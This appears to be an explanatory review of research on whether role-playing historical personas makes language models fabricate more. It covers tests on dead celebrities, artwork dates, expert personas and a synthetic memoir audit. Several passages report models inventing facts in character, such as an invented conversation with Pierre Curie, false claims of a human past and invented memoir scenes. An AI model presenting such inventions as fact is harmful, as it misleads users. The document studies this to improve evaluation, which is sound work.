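# How adopting a historical persona changes a language model's factual reliability

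## What a historical persona is and what counts as an error

A historical persona is a real person from the past, or a typical person of a past era, whom a user or developer asks a language model to speak as. People talk to such personas in chat apps, classrooms and museums, where a model may answer as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie or the film star and inventor Hedy Lamarr. Whether the role makes the model less reliable, especially about that person's own life, depends a good deal on what counts as an error.

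A user might ask a model playing Marilyn Monroe, who died in 1962, to name the 41st US president. The answer is George H. W. Bush, who took office in 1989. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on role-play and death, lists three possible replies. The model may say that it does not know, it may name Bush, or it may say that it does not know because it died in 1962 and then name Bush anyway.

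The first reply is correct as an impersonation but no use as American history, while the second is correct history but absurd coming from Monroe. The third is an odd mix of the two, in which Monroe reports her own death and then answers a question about the decades after it. Bai and colleagues expect a character to stop answering at the date of death, but they also find it plausible that a user wants a Monroe who knows everything the model knows, and they leave the choice open. None of the replies contains a fabrication about history, which is a specific claim, presented as fact, that is false or has no support in the historical record.

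### How a model comes to state falsehoods

A language model learns most of its facts during pretraining, when it is repeatedly adjusted to better predict the next word in a huge body of text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthdate, a birthplace and a university. The models first learned which answers were common, so they could give a plausible birthplace for anyone. Progress then stalled while they formed the internal pathways that connect a name to that person's facts, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people. The models learned each person's facts only after this stall, and as they did, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared in training.

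Language models get some kinds of facts wrong more often than others. A large model rarely makes mistakes in spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday, and a wrong date reads as smoothly as the right one. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified setting that the rate of false answers after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because the training text mentions them so often.

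A famous person's life includes both well-documented facts and facts that may never have been recorded. Many documents give the years of Curie's Nobel Prizes, but people also ask a persona things like what she said over breakfast on the day of the first one, which may not be in any document.

After pretraining, developers train models to decline questions they can't answer, with partial success. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in one Claude model. The model declines to answer by default, but an internal signal for a familiar name turns that default off. Sometimes the signal activates for a name the model recognises but has no other information about, and the model makes up an answer. Personas usually have famous names, so this error may matter for them too, but that is a conjecture because the experiment used ordinary questions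 about people.

A model may answer a question even when it carries some internal sign that the question has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models just before the first word of a reply. They subtracted the score of the most likely opening for an admission of ignorance, such as "don't know", from the score of the most likely other opening. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones, on average.

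### Four ways to give a model a persona

To measure what a persona does, researchers need a neutral baseline, in which the same model answers the same question with no persona assigned. This baseline may not be fully neutral. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate characters of every kind, and that the helpful assistant of an ordinary chatbot is one of them, refined by later training. On this view, a prompt to answer as Darwin replaces one character with another. A model can also change character without being given a name to adopt. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained on archaic bird names said there were 38 US states, which was correct in the 1880s.

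Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested four ways of getting a model to adopt the same fifteen historical personas, ten of them real people. The simplest is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before the conversation starts, which leaves the model itself unaltered. The prompt specified the character's identity, era and manner of speaking, and what the character could and could not know. Another method, which also leaves the model unaltered, adds up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life to the conversation. These are written in the first person and omit the name, so the model has to infer whom it is playing.

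Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, in this case 300 in-character answers for each persona. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) had earlier used fine-tuning in *Character-LLM* to build personas of Beethoven, Cleopatra and others, using roughly 1,400 to 2,200 scenes per character.

Character training is also fine-tuning, but it aims to give the model a lasting personality and outlook as well as a manner of speech. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Sturgeon and colleagues adapted. Someone first writes a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements of character. A teacher model is given the constitution and answers a set of prompts, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Training then pushes the model towards the teacher's answers and away from its own. Finally,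 the model writes about itself and converses with itself in character, and is trained on the transcripts. The personas, which included a sarcastic and a poetic assistant, held up better against attempts to make the model drop them than personas set by a system prompt.

Whether a persona is created by prompting or fine-tuning affects how well the model stays in character. Sturgeon and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, for its name, birthplace and occupation, and with only a system prompt it answered in character every time. On open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a second model scored the prompted personas 59 out of 100 for being in character and the fine-tuned ones 87. A finding about prompted personas may therefore not apply to fine-tuned ones.

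Another approach uses no persona. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes *GPT-1914*, a model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It has no later knowledge that could appear in its answers, but it is small and performs poorly.

### Five kinds of failure

A statement made in a historical persona can be judged by two criteria, whether it is true by what historians and scientists know today and whether the person would have said it. The second criterion concerns character fidelity, which is how closely an answer matches what the person would have known, believed and said, and how they would have said it. The two criteria are independent, and Sturgeon and colleagues wrote separate sets of test statements for the different combinations.

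The clearest error is a false claim about a recorded fact of the person's life. Bai and colleagues asked personas in which year they had died. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered correctly 84% of the time in role and about 91% of the time with no role. As a test of fidelity, the question is odd because nobody knows the year of their own death, so the right answer also breaks character. A wrong birthplace would be a clearer error because it is false by what we know today and the real person would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

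Invented details are harder to judge when the historical record neither confirms nor contradicts them. Wikipedia records that Beethoven's father taught him harshly. Shao and colleagues had a language model expand such entries into full scenes, with dialogue and private thoughts, and trained their Beethoven persona on the results. The model invented the lines in the scene, even though the father's harshness is documented. Those lines may suit both men, in which case they aren't errors of character fidelity. They are still fabrications, because anyone who takes them for history learns something that no document supports.

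Out-of-scope knowledge is a true statement that the person could not have known, like Monroe's naming of Bush. It falls outside the persona's knowledge boundary, which researchers usually set at the date of death. Bai and colleagues asked a Marie Curie persona about the 46th president. The persona said she did not know, offered to ask her husband, and then added, "Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden." The name is right, but the persona invented the conversation with Pierre Curie, who died in 1906, so a grader who checks only the name will miss a fabrication.

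With period beliefs, fidelity to the persona can require a false statement. One of the test statements for Darwin is that "the luminiferous aether transmits light waves", the aether being the invisible medium in which Victorian physicists thought light travelled. The statement is false, but Darwin or his contemporaries would likely have endorsed it. By the definition above, a period belief that the model presents as plain fact counts as a fabrication, so a study that groups the aether with wrong birthplaces will make a faithful persona look less accurate about biography than it is.

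The last kind of error is omitting or softening something important. A Thomas Jefferson persona might describe life at Monticello, Jefferson's Virginia plantation, without mentioning the people he enslaved there. Every sentence can be true and the account still badly misleading. Whether the omission is out of character depends on what Jefferson would have told a visitor, and he might well have left these people out. A test that grades one claim at a time won't detect this problem.

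| Failure | By today's facts | By character fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about a recorded fact of the life | Error | Error, if the person would have known the fact |
| Invented detail where the record is silent | Error: no support, possibly false | Error only if it does not fit the person |
| Out-of-scope knowledge | No error | Error |
| Period belief stated as fact | Error | No error |
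| Omission or softening | Misleading, even if each sentence is true | Error only if the person would have spoken of it |

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Much of the research on role-play reports a rate of "character hallucination", a term that is easy to misread. Most people who write about language models use "hallucination" to mean a falsehood; OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines it as a plausible but false statement. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) recounts a wider usage that divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable knowledge about the world, and faithfulness errors, which concern the context or instructions given to the model.

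Character hallucination belongs mostly with the second kind. Shao and colleagues give the example of an ancient Roman who starts writing Python code when asked, even though the code itself might work. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, adopts their term and gives the example of a Shakespeare who knows about the Second World War. The same passage defines ordinary hallucination as factually incorrect information.

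*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions to models playing 40 real and fictional characters. For questions beyond the character's knowledge, the only correct choice was to decline. In 519 cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 denied in character that it knew of a person or thing outside the character's knowledge, then picked the factually correct answer to a separate question about it. *CHARM* counts all 519 as hallucinations, which is reasonable if the aim is a convincing character. But the count doesn't tell a museum how often its Marie Curie persona makes things up, because a persona could decline every one of these questions and still invent details about its childhood.

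*FURINA* (2025), another role-play benchmark, calls the usual definition too general. For established characters, it counts cases where a model misrepresents knowledge it has from pretraining, which is much closer to the everyday sense.

### Counting fabrications

Even a researcher who counts only false claims can miss a persona's effect by choosing the wrong measure. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions about Curie's life, first as the neutral baseline and then as Curie, and every wrong answer is a specific false claim.

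| Invented figures | Neutral baseline | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 82 | 82 |
| Wrong | 5 | 16 |
| Declined | 13 | 2 |
| Accuracy (right answers, of all questions) | 82% | 82% |
| Abstention rate (declined, of all questions) | 13% | 2% |
| Conditional accuracy (right answers, of questions not declined) | 94% | 84% |
| Fabrication rate (fabricated answers, of all questions) | 5% | 16% |

The persona gives eleven fewer refusals and eleven more false answers, so the fabrication rate slightly more than triples while accuracy stays the same. Conditional accuracy falls from 82 out of 87 to 82 out of 98, but it does not measure how often a visitor's question will get a false answer.

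Real models differ in this way without any persona. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports 24% accuracy for its o4-mini model and 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for the newer model, which declined to answer about half. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both score 38.8% correct, but Llama's hallucination rate is 30% and Gemma's is almost 59%.

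Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors. A right answer earns one point, a refusal earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *L* points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 1, that threshold is 50%, and the invented baseline scores 77 points to the persona's 66. With *L* = 3, the threshold is 75%, and the baseline scores 67 to the persona's 34. The size of the penalty should depend on how much harm a false answer does to the person who hears it.

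A model that declines every question has a fabrication rate of zero, so a low rate does not prove that a persona is useful. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, declined 56% of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. Evaluations therefore need to report the abstention rate alongside the fabrication rate.

Role-play also makes grading harder. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that a grader that looks for exact wording can mark a valid answer wrong, and this seems likely to happen more often to a persona with an ornate Victorian voice than to a plain assistant. The Monroe persona that says she does not know and names Bush anyway is also hard to grade. Bai and colleagues label that reply both an abstention and an answer, and they track a separate answer rate, the share of replies that give an explicit answer, to catch such cases. Their conditional accuracy excludes every reply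 labeled an abstention, so if Monroe had said she did not know and then named the wrong president, the mistake would not have lowered her score, though it should count as a fabrication.

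## Experiments that ask the same question with and without a persona

### How often models get people wrong with no persona

Models make mistakes about people's lives even without a persona, so researchers have to subtract those mistakes before attributing the rest to the persona. The number of mistakes without a persona depends on the test, especially on whether the model can look things up.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test on FActScore, a collection of prompts that ask for biographies of notable people. An older OpenAI model, o3, listed every factual claim in each biography and checked the claims on the web in batches of ten. When the models writing the biographies could also browse the web, OpenAI measured error rates between 1.0% and 5.7% of claims across five models. gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model of that release, had an error rate of about 1%, less than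 a fifth of o3's. At a 1% error rate, a biography with fifty claims would contain at least one error about 40% of the time if errors are independent.

Results are much worse without web access. On SimpleQA, the short factual questions mentioned earlier, which cover all subjects, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. OpenAI's PersonQA test asks only about people. In published scores collected by Puneet Anand of the software company AIMon, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) answered 78% correctly and 19% wrongly, while the smaller o4-mini (April 2025) answered 36% correctly and 48% wrongly. *FactNet* (2026) turns entries in a large fact database into one-line questions, such as when Albert Einstein was born. GPT-4o answered 31.7% of the English questions about people and organisations wrongly and declined to answer only 2.5%.

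All of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Comparable figures for late-2026 models do not seem to be public, and the older numbers probably overstate how often newer models err. Models improved quickly before 2025. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recounts that in 2023, Min and colleagues found support for only 58% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT.

### A hundred dead celebrities and the US presidents

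Bai and colleagues made the most direct comparison for historical personas. They picked 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, including Oscar Wilde, Harriet Tubman, Groucho Marx and Richard Feynman. In the persona condition, they instructed the model to play the role given to it and output only the answer, then added a line such as "You are Marilyn Monroe". The baseline prompt kept only the instruction to output the answer.

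Both conditions then used the same two kinds of question about US presidents. One gave the president's number, as in the question about the 41st, and the other gave a year up to thirty years before or after the person's death. GPT-4o-mini marked the replies. On a sample of 162, it agreed with human markers 96% of the time about whether a reply was an answer or an abstention, and every time about whether the answer was right.

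With no role, all four models in the experiment named the right president every time. When the models played a role, conditional accuracy fell 8 points, to 92%, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and 8.2 points for GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model. It fell very little for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only large model of the four.

Only a wrong name can lower conditional accuracy, so the drop reflects false answers. The presidents result is therefore more useful for studying factual reliability than the many role-play studies that count knowledge outside the persona's scope as hallucination.

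Accuracy also fell when the models played six living celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Elon Musk, who could be expected to know the presidents up to the present. Taking a role therefore seems to reduce accuracy even when the role gives no reason for ignorance, as it would for a persona who died in 1962 and is asked about 1989.

It is harder to say how much of that drop comes from the persona and how much from the extra words in the prompt, because Bai and colleagues did not test a prompt with an equally long but irrelevant sentence in place of the role. The baseline was also 100%, so any change in wording that affected the score could only have lowered it.

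Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, ran a control of this kind. They gave seven models 162 personas, such as a teacher or a woman, and compared them with thirty paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". On all five question sets, results varied more between personas than between paraphrases. So a persona usually changes results more than rewording does, but we can't tell from this how much of the 8 points comes from the persona and how much from the rewording.

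The models also rarely stayed within the persona's knowledge boundary. On questions about the years after the persona's death, Llama abstained 18.7% of the time and Claude 9.6%, while Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano almost never did. Llama still gave a name in 93.8% of its replies to these questions, because more than half the time that it abstained, it went on to answer anyway. For Llama and Claude, abstention rose gradually over the years after the death, with no jump at the date of death, which suggests that they had no definite boundary, even a misplaced one.

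### Dates of death and dates inside the model

Only two of the questions concern the persona's own life, and Bai and colleagues report the answers to these for Llama alone. On the year of death, as noted earlier, Llama scored 84% in role and about 91% with no role. On whether the person is dead or alive, it answered correctly 88.9% of the time in role and every time with no role.

The gap on "dead or alive" is bigger, but it is weaker evidence about truthfulness. An actor playing Amelia Earhart would say she is alive if asked, and nobody in the audience would take that for a biographical claim. A wrong year of death is more telling, because it is false and nothing about the role calls for it. But that gap is only seven points, which is about one and a half standard errors if Llama answered once for each of the hundred figures, and chance could easily produce it. It is therefore only weak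 evidence that role-play makes a model worse at a fact of the persona's life.

To find out what goes wrong, Bai and colleagues used linear probes, simple formulas fitted to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used one probe to predict whether a person was dead, with data on a thousand dead and a thousand living people. For Llama, the probe was right nearly 100% of the time when the prompt was "Tell me something about" the person, and about 85% of the time when the prompt was "You are" the person.

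Other probes classified whether the person was dead or alive in a given year. They were less accurate the closer that year was to the person's death, whether or not the model was given a role. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model has no precise internal record of the year of death, which would explain why abstention rises so slowly after that year.

Another probe used Llama's activations to predict the calendar year for questions about a particular year of a president's term, such as the third year of the 32nd president's. Its typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) was 2.6 years without a role and 10.8 years in role. For Gemma, the error rose from 2.2 to 5.4 years. The predicted dates still stayed in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.974 for Llama in role, where 1 would be perfect. Bai and colleagues interpret this as a shift in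 the model's dates that leaves their order mostly intact, and they suggest that this shift causes the wrong answers.

That is plausible for the presidents, but some or all of the probe's larger error could come from a harder fitting problem rather than a change in the information the model encodes. The persona prompts contain many different names, and the presidents' dates supplied only 277 questions. A formula fitted to so little data may predict less well simply because its inputs vary more.

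### The artwork questions

The most dramatic result in the experiment came from questions about artworks rather than presidents. Bai and colleagues asked every persona 100 yes/no questions about whether a given artwork came out in a given year. Llama's conditional accuracy fell from 85.0% to 38.6%, and Gemma's from 93.0% to 81.8%. Taken at face value, these results mean that playing a dead celebrity removes more than half of Llama's knowledge of release dates.

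This result probably should not be taken at face value. Suppose a model playing Monroe is asked whether a film from 2005 came out in 2005. The true answer is yes, while Bai and colleagues expect a faithful persona to say she doesn't know. But the prompt tells the model to output only the answer, and a curt "no" is a natural reply from someone who has never heard of the film. That "no" is factually wrong and would mislead a visitor who believed it, but it is quite defensible as acting and isn't evidence that the role has damaged the model's knowledge of films.

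How often this happened depends on how many of the works came out after the personas had died, which Bai and colleagues do not report. They do list the number of questions for each five-year period from 1950 to 2019 in a related test on works from the same dataset. About 65% of those 5,159 questions concern works from 1995 or later, by which time all hundred figures were dead. If the yes/no questions have a similar mix, most of them are about works the persona could not have known.

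Simple ignorance also seems unlikely to explain the score. A model that had forgotten every date and guessed at random would get about 50%, whatever the mix of right answers. To score 38.6%, it has to be systematically wrong, most obviously through a bias towards one answer. If 60 of the 100 correct answers were "yes" and a persona said "no" to everything, it would score 40%. Bai and colleagues don't report how many correct answers were "yes" either. Splitting each persona's answers by whether the work came before or after the person's death would show how much of the drop is a refusal to recognise later works.

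The paper's own probe gives another reason for doubt. On artworks, Llama's internal dating error rose only from 7.3 to 7.7 years in role, but its accuracy fell by 46 points. Gemma's error rose more, from 8.2 to 8.9 years, but its accuracy fell by only 11 points. A shift of less than a year can hardly explain Llama's drop, and if it did, Gemma's accuracy should have fallen more than Llama's. A tendency to say "no" fits these results better, although nobody has tested that explanation.

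### A stricter prompt

Bai and colleagues then tried to fix the abstention problem with instructions. The stricter prompt gave the model the persona's year of death and told it to compare that year with the date of the event, then abstain if the event came later and answer correctly if it came earlier.

Abstention on questions about the years after the character's death rose by 75.5 points for Llama, 66.1 for Gemma, 88.4 for Claude and 87.4 for GPT-4.1-nano. Llama responses that claimed ignorance and then gave an answer nearly disappeared. But conditional accuracy fell again, by 6.5 points for Llama and 8.1 for Gemma compared with the ordinary persona prompt. It also fell by 7.3 points for Claude, whose accuracy had barely dropped before, and by 13.7 for GPT-4.1-nano. Bai and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off, in which deeper immersion in the character moves the model's internal dates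 further from the real ones.

Part of the second fall may come from how the score is calculated. With the stricter prompt, most questions about the years after the death drop out of the calculation, so the two scores are based on different sets of questions. The remaining questions, about earlier presidents, may be harder for a model in role.

If Llama's accuracy were the same for the years before and after the person's death, the ordinary prompt would lead it to name the wrong president in about 6.5% of replies about the later years. The stricter prompt would do so in under 1%, because the persona declines nearly all of those questions. For questions about the person's lifetime, which the persona should still answer, the share of false replies would rise from about 8% to as much as 14.5%. A museum that adopted the stricter prompt might get fewer absurd answers about later events but more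 mistakes about the person's lifetime, which is what visitors come to ask about. These are rough estimates from published averages, since Bai and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the two periods.

These results may not carry over to the models people use now. Three of the four models that Bai and colleagues tested in 2025 were small, and a current model playing Monroe would very likely get the presidents right under the ordinary prompt, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly did. The stricter prompt is more worrying because it made even the large model somewhat less accurate on facts it otherwise recalled perfectly. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models of late 2026, so the exact percentages are best read as a record of the models tested. The finding more likely to hold is that an instruction about what a character may know can disrupt answers it was not meant to affect.

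### Experts, professors and other roles

Far more experiments have tested generic personas than personas of particular people. Developers often begin a prompt with "You are an expert in" some subject, hoping for better answers, and researchers have tested whether this works. They usually use MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from law to physics.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compiled 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend. They asked open models from four families 2,410 MMLU questions, both with prompts like "You are a lawyer" and with no role. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy compared with using no role. Most made no difference, and a few reduced accuracy, such as "ecologist" for Mistral 7B.

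The effect of roles did not depend consistently on model size. More roles lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B than of the smaller Llama 3 model, while none of the 162 roles noticeably changed Qwen2.5's accuracy at either 7 or 72 billion parameters. For most questions, at least one role led to the right answer, but Zheng and colleagues could not predict which one much better than chance.

More recently, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found a clearer loss of accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, they tested twelve personas on six models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one.

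Personas also made answers to open questions less accurate. Without a persona, Mistral 7B correctly answered 35/36 when asked for the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. With the persona of a mathematics expert, it started by adding 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes. The same personas improved tone and formatting and made models refuse harmful requests more often. Hu and colleagues suggest, but don't directly test, that a persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling what it learned in pretraining.

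In their largest loss, Llama 3.1 8B with expert personas fell from 68.4% to 46.3% on MMLU overall, and from 77.3% to 21.8% in the social sciences. The social science score is somewhat suspicious because blind guessing among four options gets 25%. A model that merely recalled less would fall towards 25%, not below it. The persona seems more likely to have disrupted the form of the replies, so that the model kept choosing one letter or wrote answers that the scoring did not recognise.

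In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (October 2026), Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues tested the same model along with seven others and found the opposite. They wrote 296 questions about family customs, festivals, food, funerals, proverbs and etiquette among the Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria, and had native speakers verify them. The models answered in multiple-choice form in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two, first with no persona and then with ten personas. These were five social roles, such as a professor, a married woman and a teenage boy, each placed in two Nigerian states.

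The ten personas raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 10.4 points on average. All of them helped, and the professor helped most, adding 12.8 points. GPT-4o mini gained 1.6 points. AfriqueQwen 14B, a model trained for African languages, lost five to six points under every persona, and Llama 3.3 70B also lost accuracy. The personas made no significant difference to Llama 3 8B Lite, GPT-OSS 120B or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

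The biggest loss, 8.5 points for GPT-OSS 20B, means little because 60% of that model's replies were blank. The model had used up its word limit on reasoning before it could answer. When it did answer, it was right 97% of the time.

The persona's supposed knowledge had little effect on accuracy. Moving a persona from one state to the other changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, and for most models the professor persona scored barely higher than the others. Uzor and colleagues doubt that the persona gave Llama any knowledge of Igbo life and think it just prompted the model to answer more carefully.

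Here are the results for Llama 3.1 8B side by side.

| Experiment | Persona | Questions | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Historical figures | US presidents | −8 |
| Bai and colleagues | Historical figures | Year of the persona's death | −7 |
| Bai and colleagues | Historical figures | Release dates of artworks | −46.4 |
| Hu and colleagues | Experts in the subject | MMLU | −22.1 |
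| Uzor and colleagues | Ten Igbo social roles | Igbo culture | +10.4 |

A persona can lower one small model's accuracy by 46 points or raise it by 10, depending on the role, the questions and how the scoring treats odd replies. Any general claim about whether personas lower accuracy averages over very mixed results.

### What carries over to a named person

Unlike Darwin, a role like "ecologist" has no biography to get wrong and no date of death. It also implies competence in a subject, while Darwin's role implies ignorance of everything after 1882 and belief in some things now known to be false. So we can't assume that a historical persona would have an effect of the same size as in these studies, or arguably even in the same direction. Darwin's name might even improve accuracy if it helps the model recall facts it learned together with the name, although a plain question about Darwin also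 contains his name.

Hu and colleagues found that longer persona descriptions lowered accuracy more, which seems relevant because historical personas tend to have long descriptions, with an era, a manner of speech and a list of things the character can't know. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance even in the largest models, while expert personas mostly helped or did no harm. Darwin's name is central to a Darwin persona, unlike the incidental names in that study, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a strong model will ignore irrelevant details. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Who's Asking?* that describing the person asking, for example as a pupil preparing for a science fair, can also change whether an answer is correct.

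The bigger obstacle is that almost all of these experiments require only a letter, a name or a yes or no, which gives a model little opportunity to invent anything. Uzor and colleagues show how much this can hide. On the same 59 questions, with no persona, GPT-4o mini picked the correct option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation in its own words only 2.3% of the time. The corresponding figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 97.2% and 26.0%. A single native speaker marked the explanations, so the exact scores may be harsh, but strict marking is unlikely to account for such a wide gap. They did not test the open questions with personas, which is the combination a museum visitor encounters.

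### The comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have measured whether a persona makes a model fabricate more about the person it is playing. To test this, people could talk freely with a model playing Marie Curie and put the same questions about her to the same model with no persona. Someone who knows the sources would then count the false or unsupported claims about her life in each set of answers.

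Several studies come close to this kind of experiment. Sturgeon and colleagues compared historical personas with a neutral model, but mainly to see whether the model's internal representation of what is true had changed. Abstention benchmarks only check whether a persona declines questions about the future. Herbold and colleagues (2026) had people compare a model's impersonations of real speakers with what the speakers had said. A clear majority preferred the impersonations for coherence and relevance, according to 404 Media, but the participants were not judging whether the answers were true.

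*Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) counted invented autobiography, but not in the role of a historical figure. Users in the test shared an experience of their own and asked the model to respond in kind. A reasoning model falsely claimed a human past on about 40% of turns, with statements such as "I also grew up around the elderly". Under a plain assistant prompt, the rate was 22%. Models evidently invent first-person memories even when nobody assigns them a persona, so a fair test of the Curie persona can't assume that the neutral baseline is free of invention.

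*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) comes closest to a count for a real person. In 2025, Renze, a professional author, used several OpenAI models to draft a book of 366 daily entries in the first person as herself. Each entry told a story from her life and drew a lesson from it. The documented instructions were a template, two sample days containing some personal facts, and a quotation for the day. In 2026, AI agents checked the central scene of every entry against her two memoirs, her other published writing, her talks and other records.

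They could confirm the scene in 12 of the 366 entries. Another 227 entries built an invented episode around a real employer, place or acquaintance. In 108 they found nothing that tied the scene to the record, and the remaining 19 contradicted the record. Over the year, the models gave Renze children she doesn't have, a history of ocean sailing, and a car accident in adulthood, when the real one happened in her teens.

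How many of these are fabrications depends on whether unconfirmed scenes count. Renze counts only the 19 contradicted entries (5.2%), because an unconfirmed scene might have happened without anyone writing it down. The broader definition used here includes claims with no support, so all 354 unconfirmed scenes (96.7%) would count. The share of scenes that never happened is surely closer to the higher figure, given how little information the models had.

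Language models also did the checking, and Renze ruled on only four points. Two more AI raters each checked 60 entries, and at least 95% of the time they agreed with the original verdict on whether a scene was confirmed. They agreed much less often on the kind of failure, so the 227 to 108 split between kinds is uncertain.

Newer models did no better. Renze gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions for 60 of the days, and none of the 120 new entries contained a scene that the raters could confirm. This suggests that the problem is not limited to the small models of 2024, and that a model may know who every president was and still invent the events of a particular day.

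But the template practically required invention, because it called for a personal anecdote every day and the models knew only a handful of facts about a living author with far less written about him than Curie. Asking the Curie persona to describe a day in the laboratory also requires invention, while asking when she won her first Nobel Prize does not. The entries about Renze suggest that her description may set a scene that never happened in a real place with real colleagues.

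The audit's main weakness is that it has no baseline without a persona. The same models might have invented just as much if Renze had asked for third-person stories about herself. Running that version with the same quotations and checks would have shown how much of the invention came from speaking as her and how much came from the request for a story.

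## Benchmarks of whether a model keeps to what the person knew

Many role-play benchmarks reward a model for declining questions that its character could not have answered, so a poor score alone doesn't show that the model fabricates in character. But some failing answers are false as well as out of character, and in one case the published counts show roughly how many.

### Recognising a boundary and respecting it

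*CHARM*, which Han and colleagues published in September 2026, is the most detailed of these benchmarks. Its 40 characters, half real and half fictional, include eight each from the English-speaking countries, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Models playing the 20 historical characters, who include Shakespeare, Confucius, Don Quixote and the Javanese prince Diponegoro, answer questions about 30 modern concepts and about more recent people and characters from their characters' regions.

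Each model takes two tests in separate conversations. Suppose it is playing Shakespeare, and the subject is Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*. The awareness test asks whether he knows Beth Harmon, and the right answer is no. The compliance test asks who taught her to play chess and offers five options:

- the president of the local chess club
- Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at the orphanage
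- Mr. Shaibel, the librarian at the orphanage
- a famous author of chess books
- "I cannot answer that question"

Only the last option is marked correct. The custodian is the true answer, but the person being played would not know that. A response that denies all knowledge of Beth Harmon and then picks him identifies the limit of the person's knowledge but does not keep to it.

| Model | Recognised the boundary | Abstained when tested | Recognised it but answered anyway |
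|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 33.6% |

Han and colleagues conclude that models mostly fail at restraint rather than recognition, and the results support this. Of the three small open models they also tested, only Qwen3 8B had much trouble with recognition, at 62.6%.

Neither score penalizes a model for saying too little. The right answer to every awareness question is no, and the right response to every compliance question is to decline, so a model that denied knowing anything and declined every request would score 100% on both.

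### What the models said when they should have declined

The compliance questions are about either modern concepts or people and characters, and a wrong answer means something different in each case. One question about modern concepts asks Shakespeare what he usually does when his smartphone battery dies. He had no smartphone, so every option except declining is a false claim about his life. The questions about people and characters, like the one about Beth Harmon, include one true option, so a model can answer wrongly by stating something true that the person couldn't have known.

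| Model | Recognised but answered: modern concepts | Recognised but answered: people and characters | True answers among the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 78.0% | about 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5% | 87.8% | about 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 55.6% | about 95% |

The last column is calculated from the counts that Han and colleagues published. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, most failures on people and characters were true statements that the character could not have known. For GPT-4o, only 11% were true. Picking at random among the four substantive options would have given 25%, so the model tended to avoid the true one. The prompt told the models to choose the answer the character would most likely give, and GPT-4o may have tried to show the character's ignorance by picking a false answer, much as a persona might say "no" to a question about a film it could not have seen.

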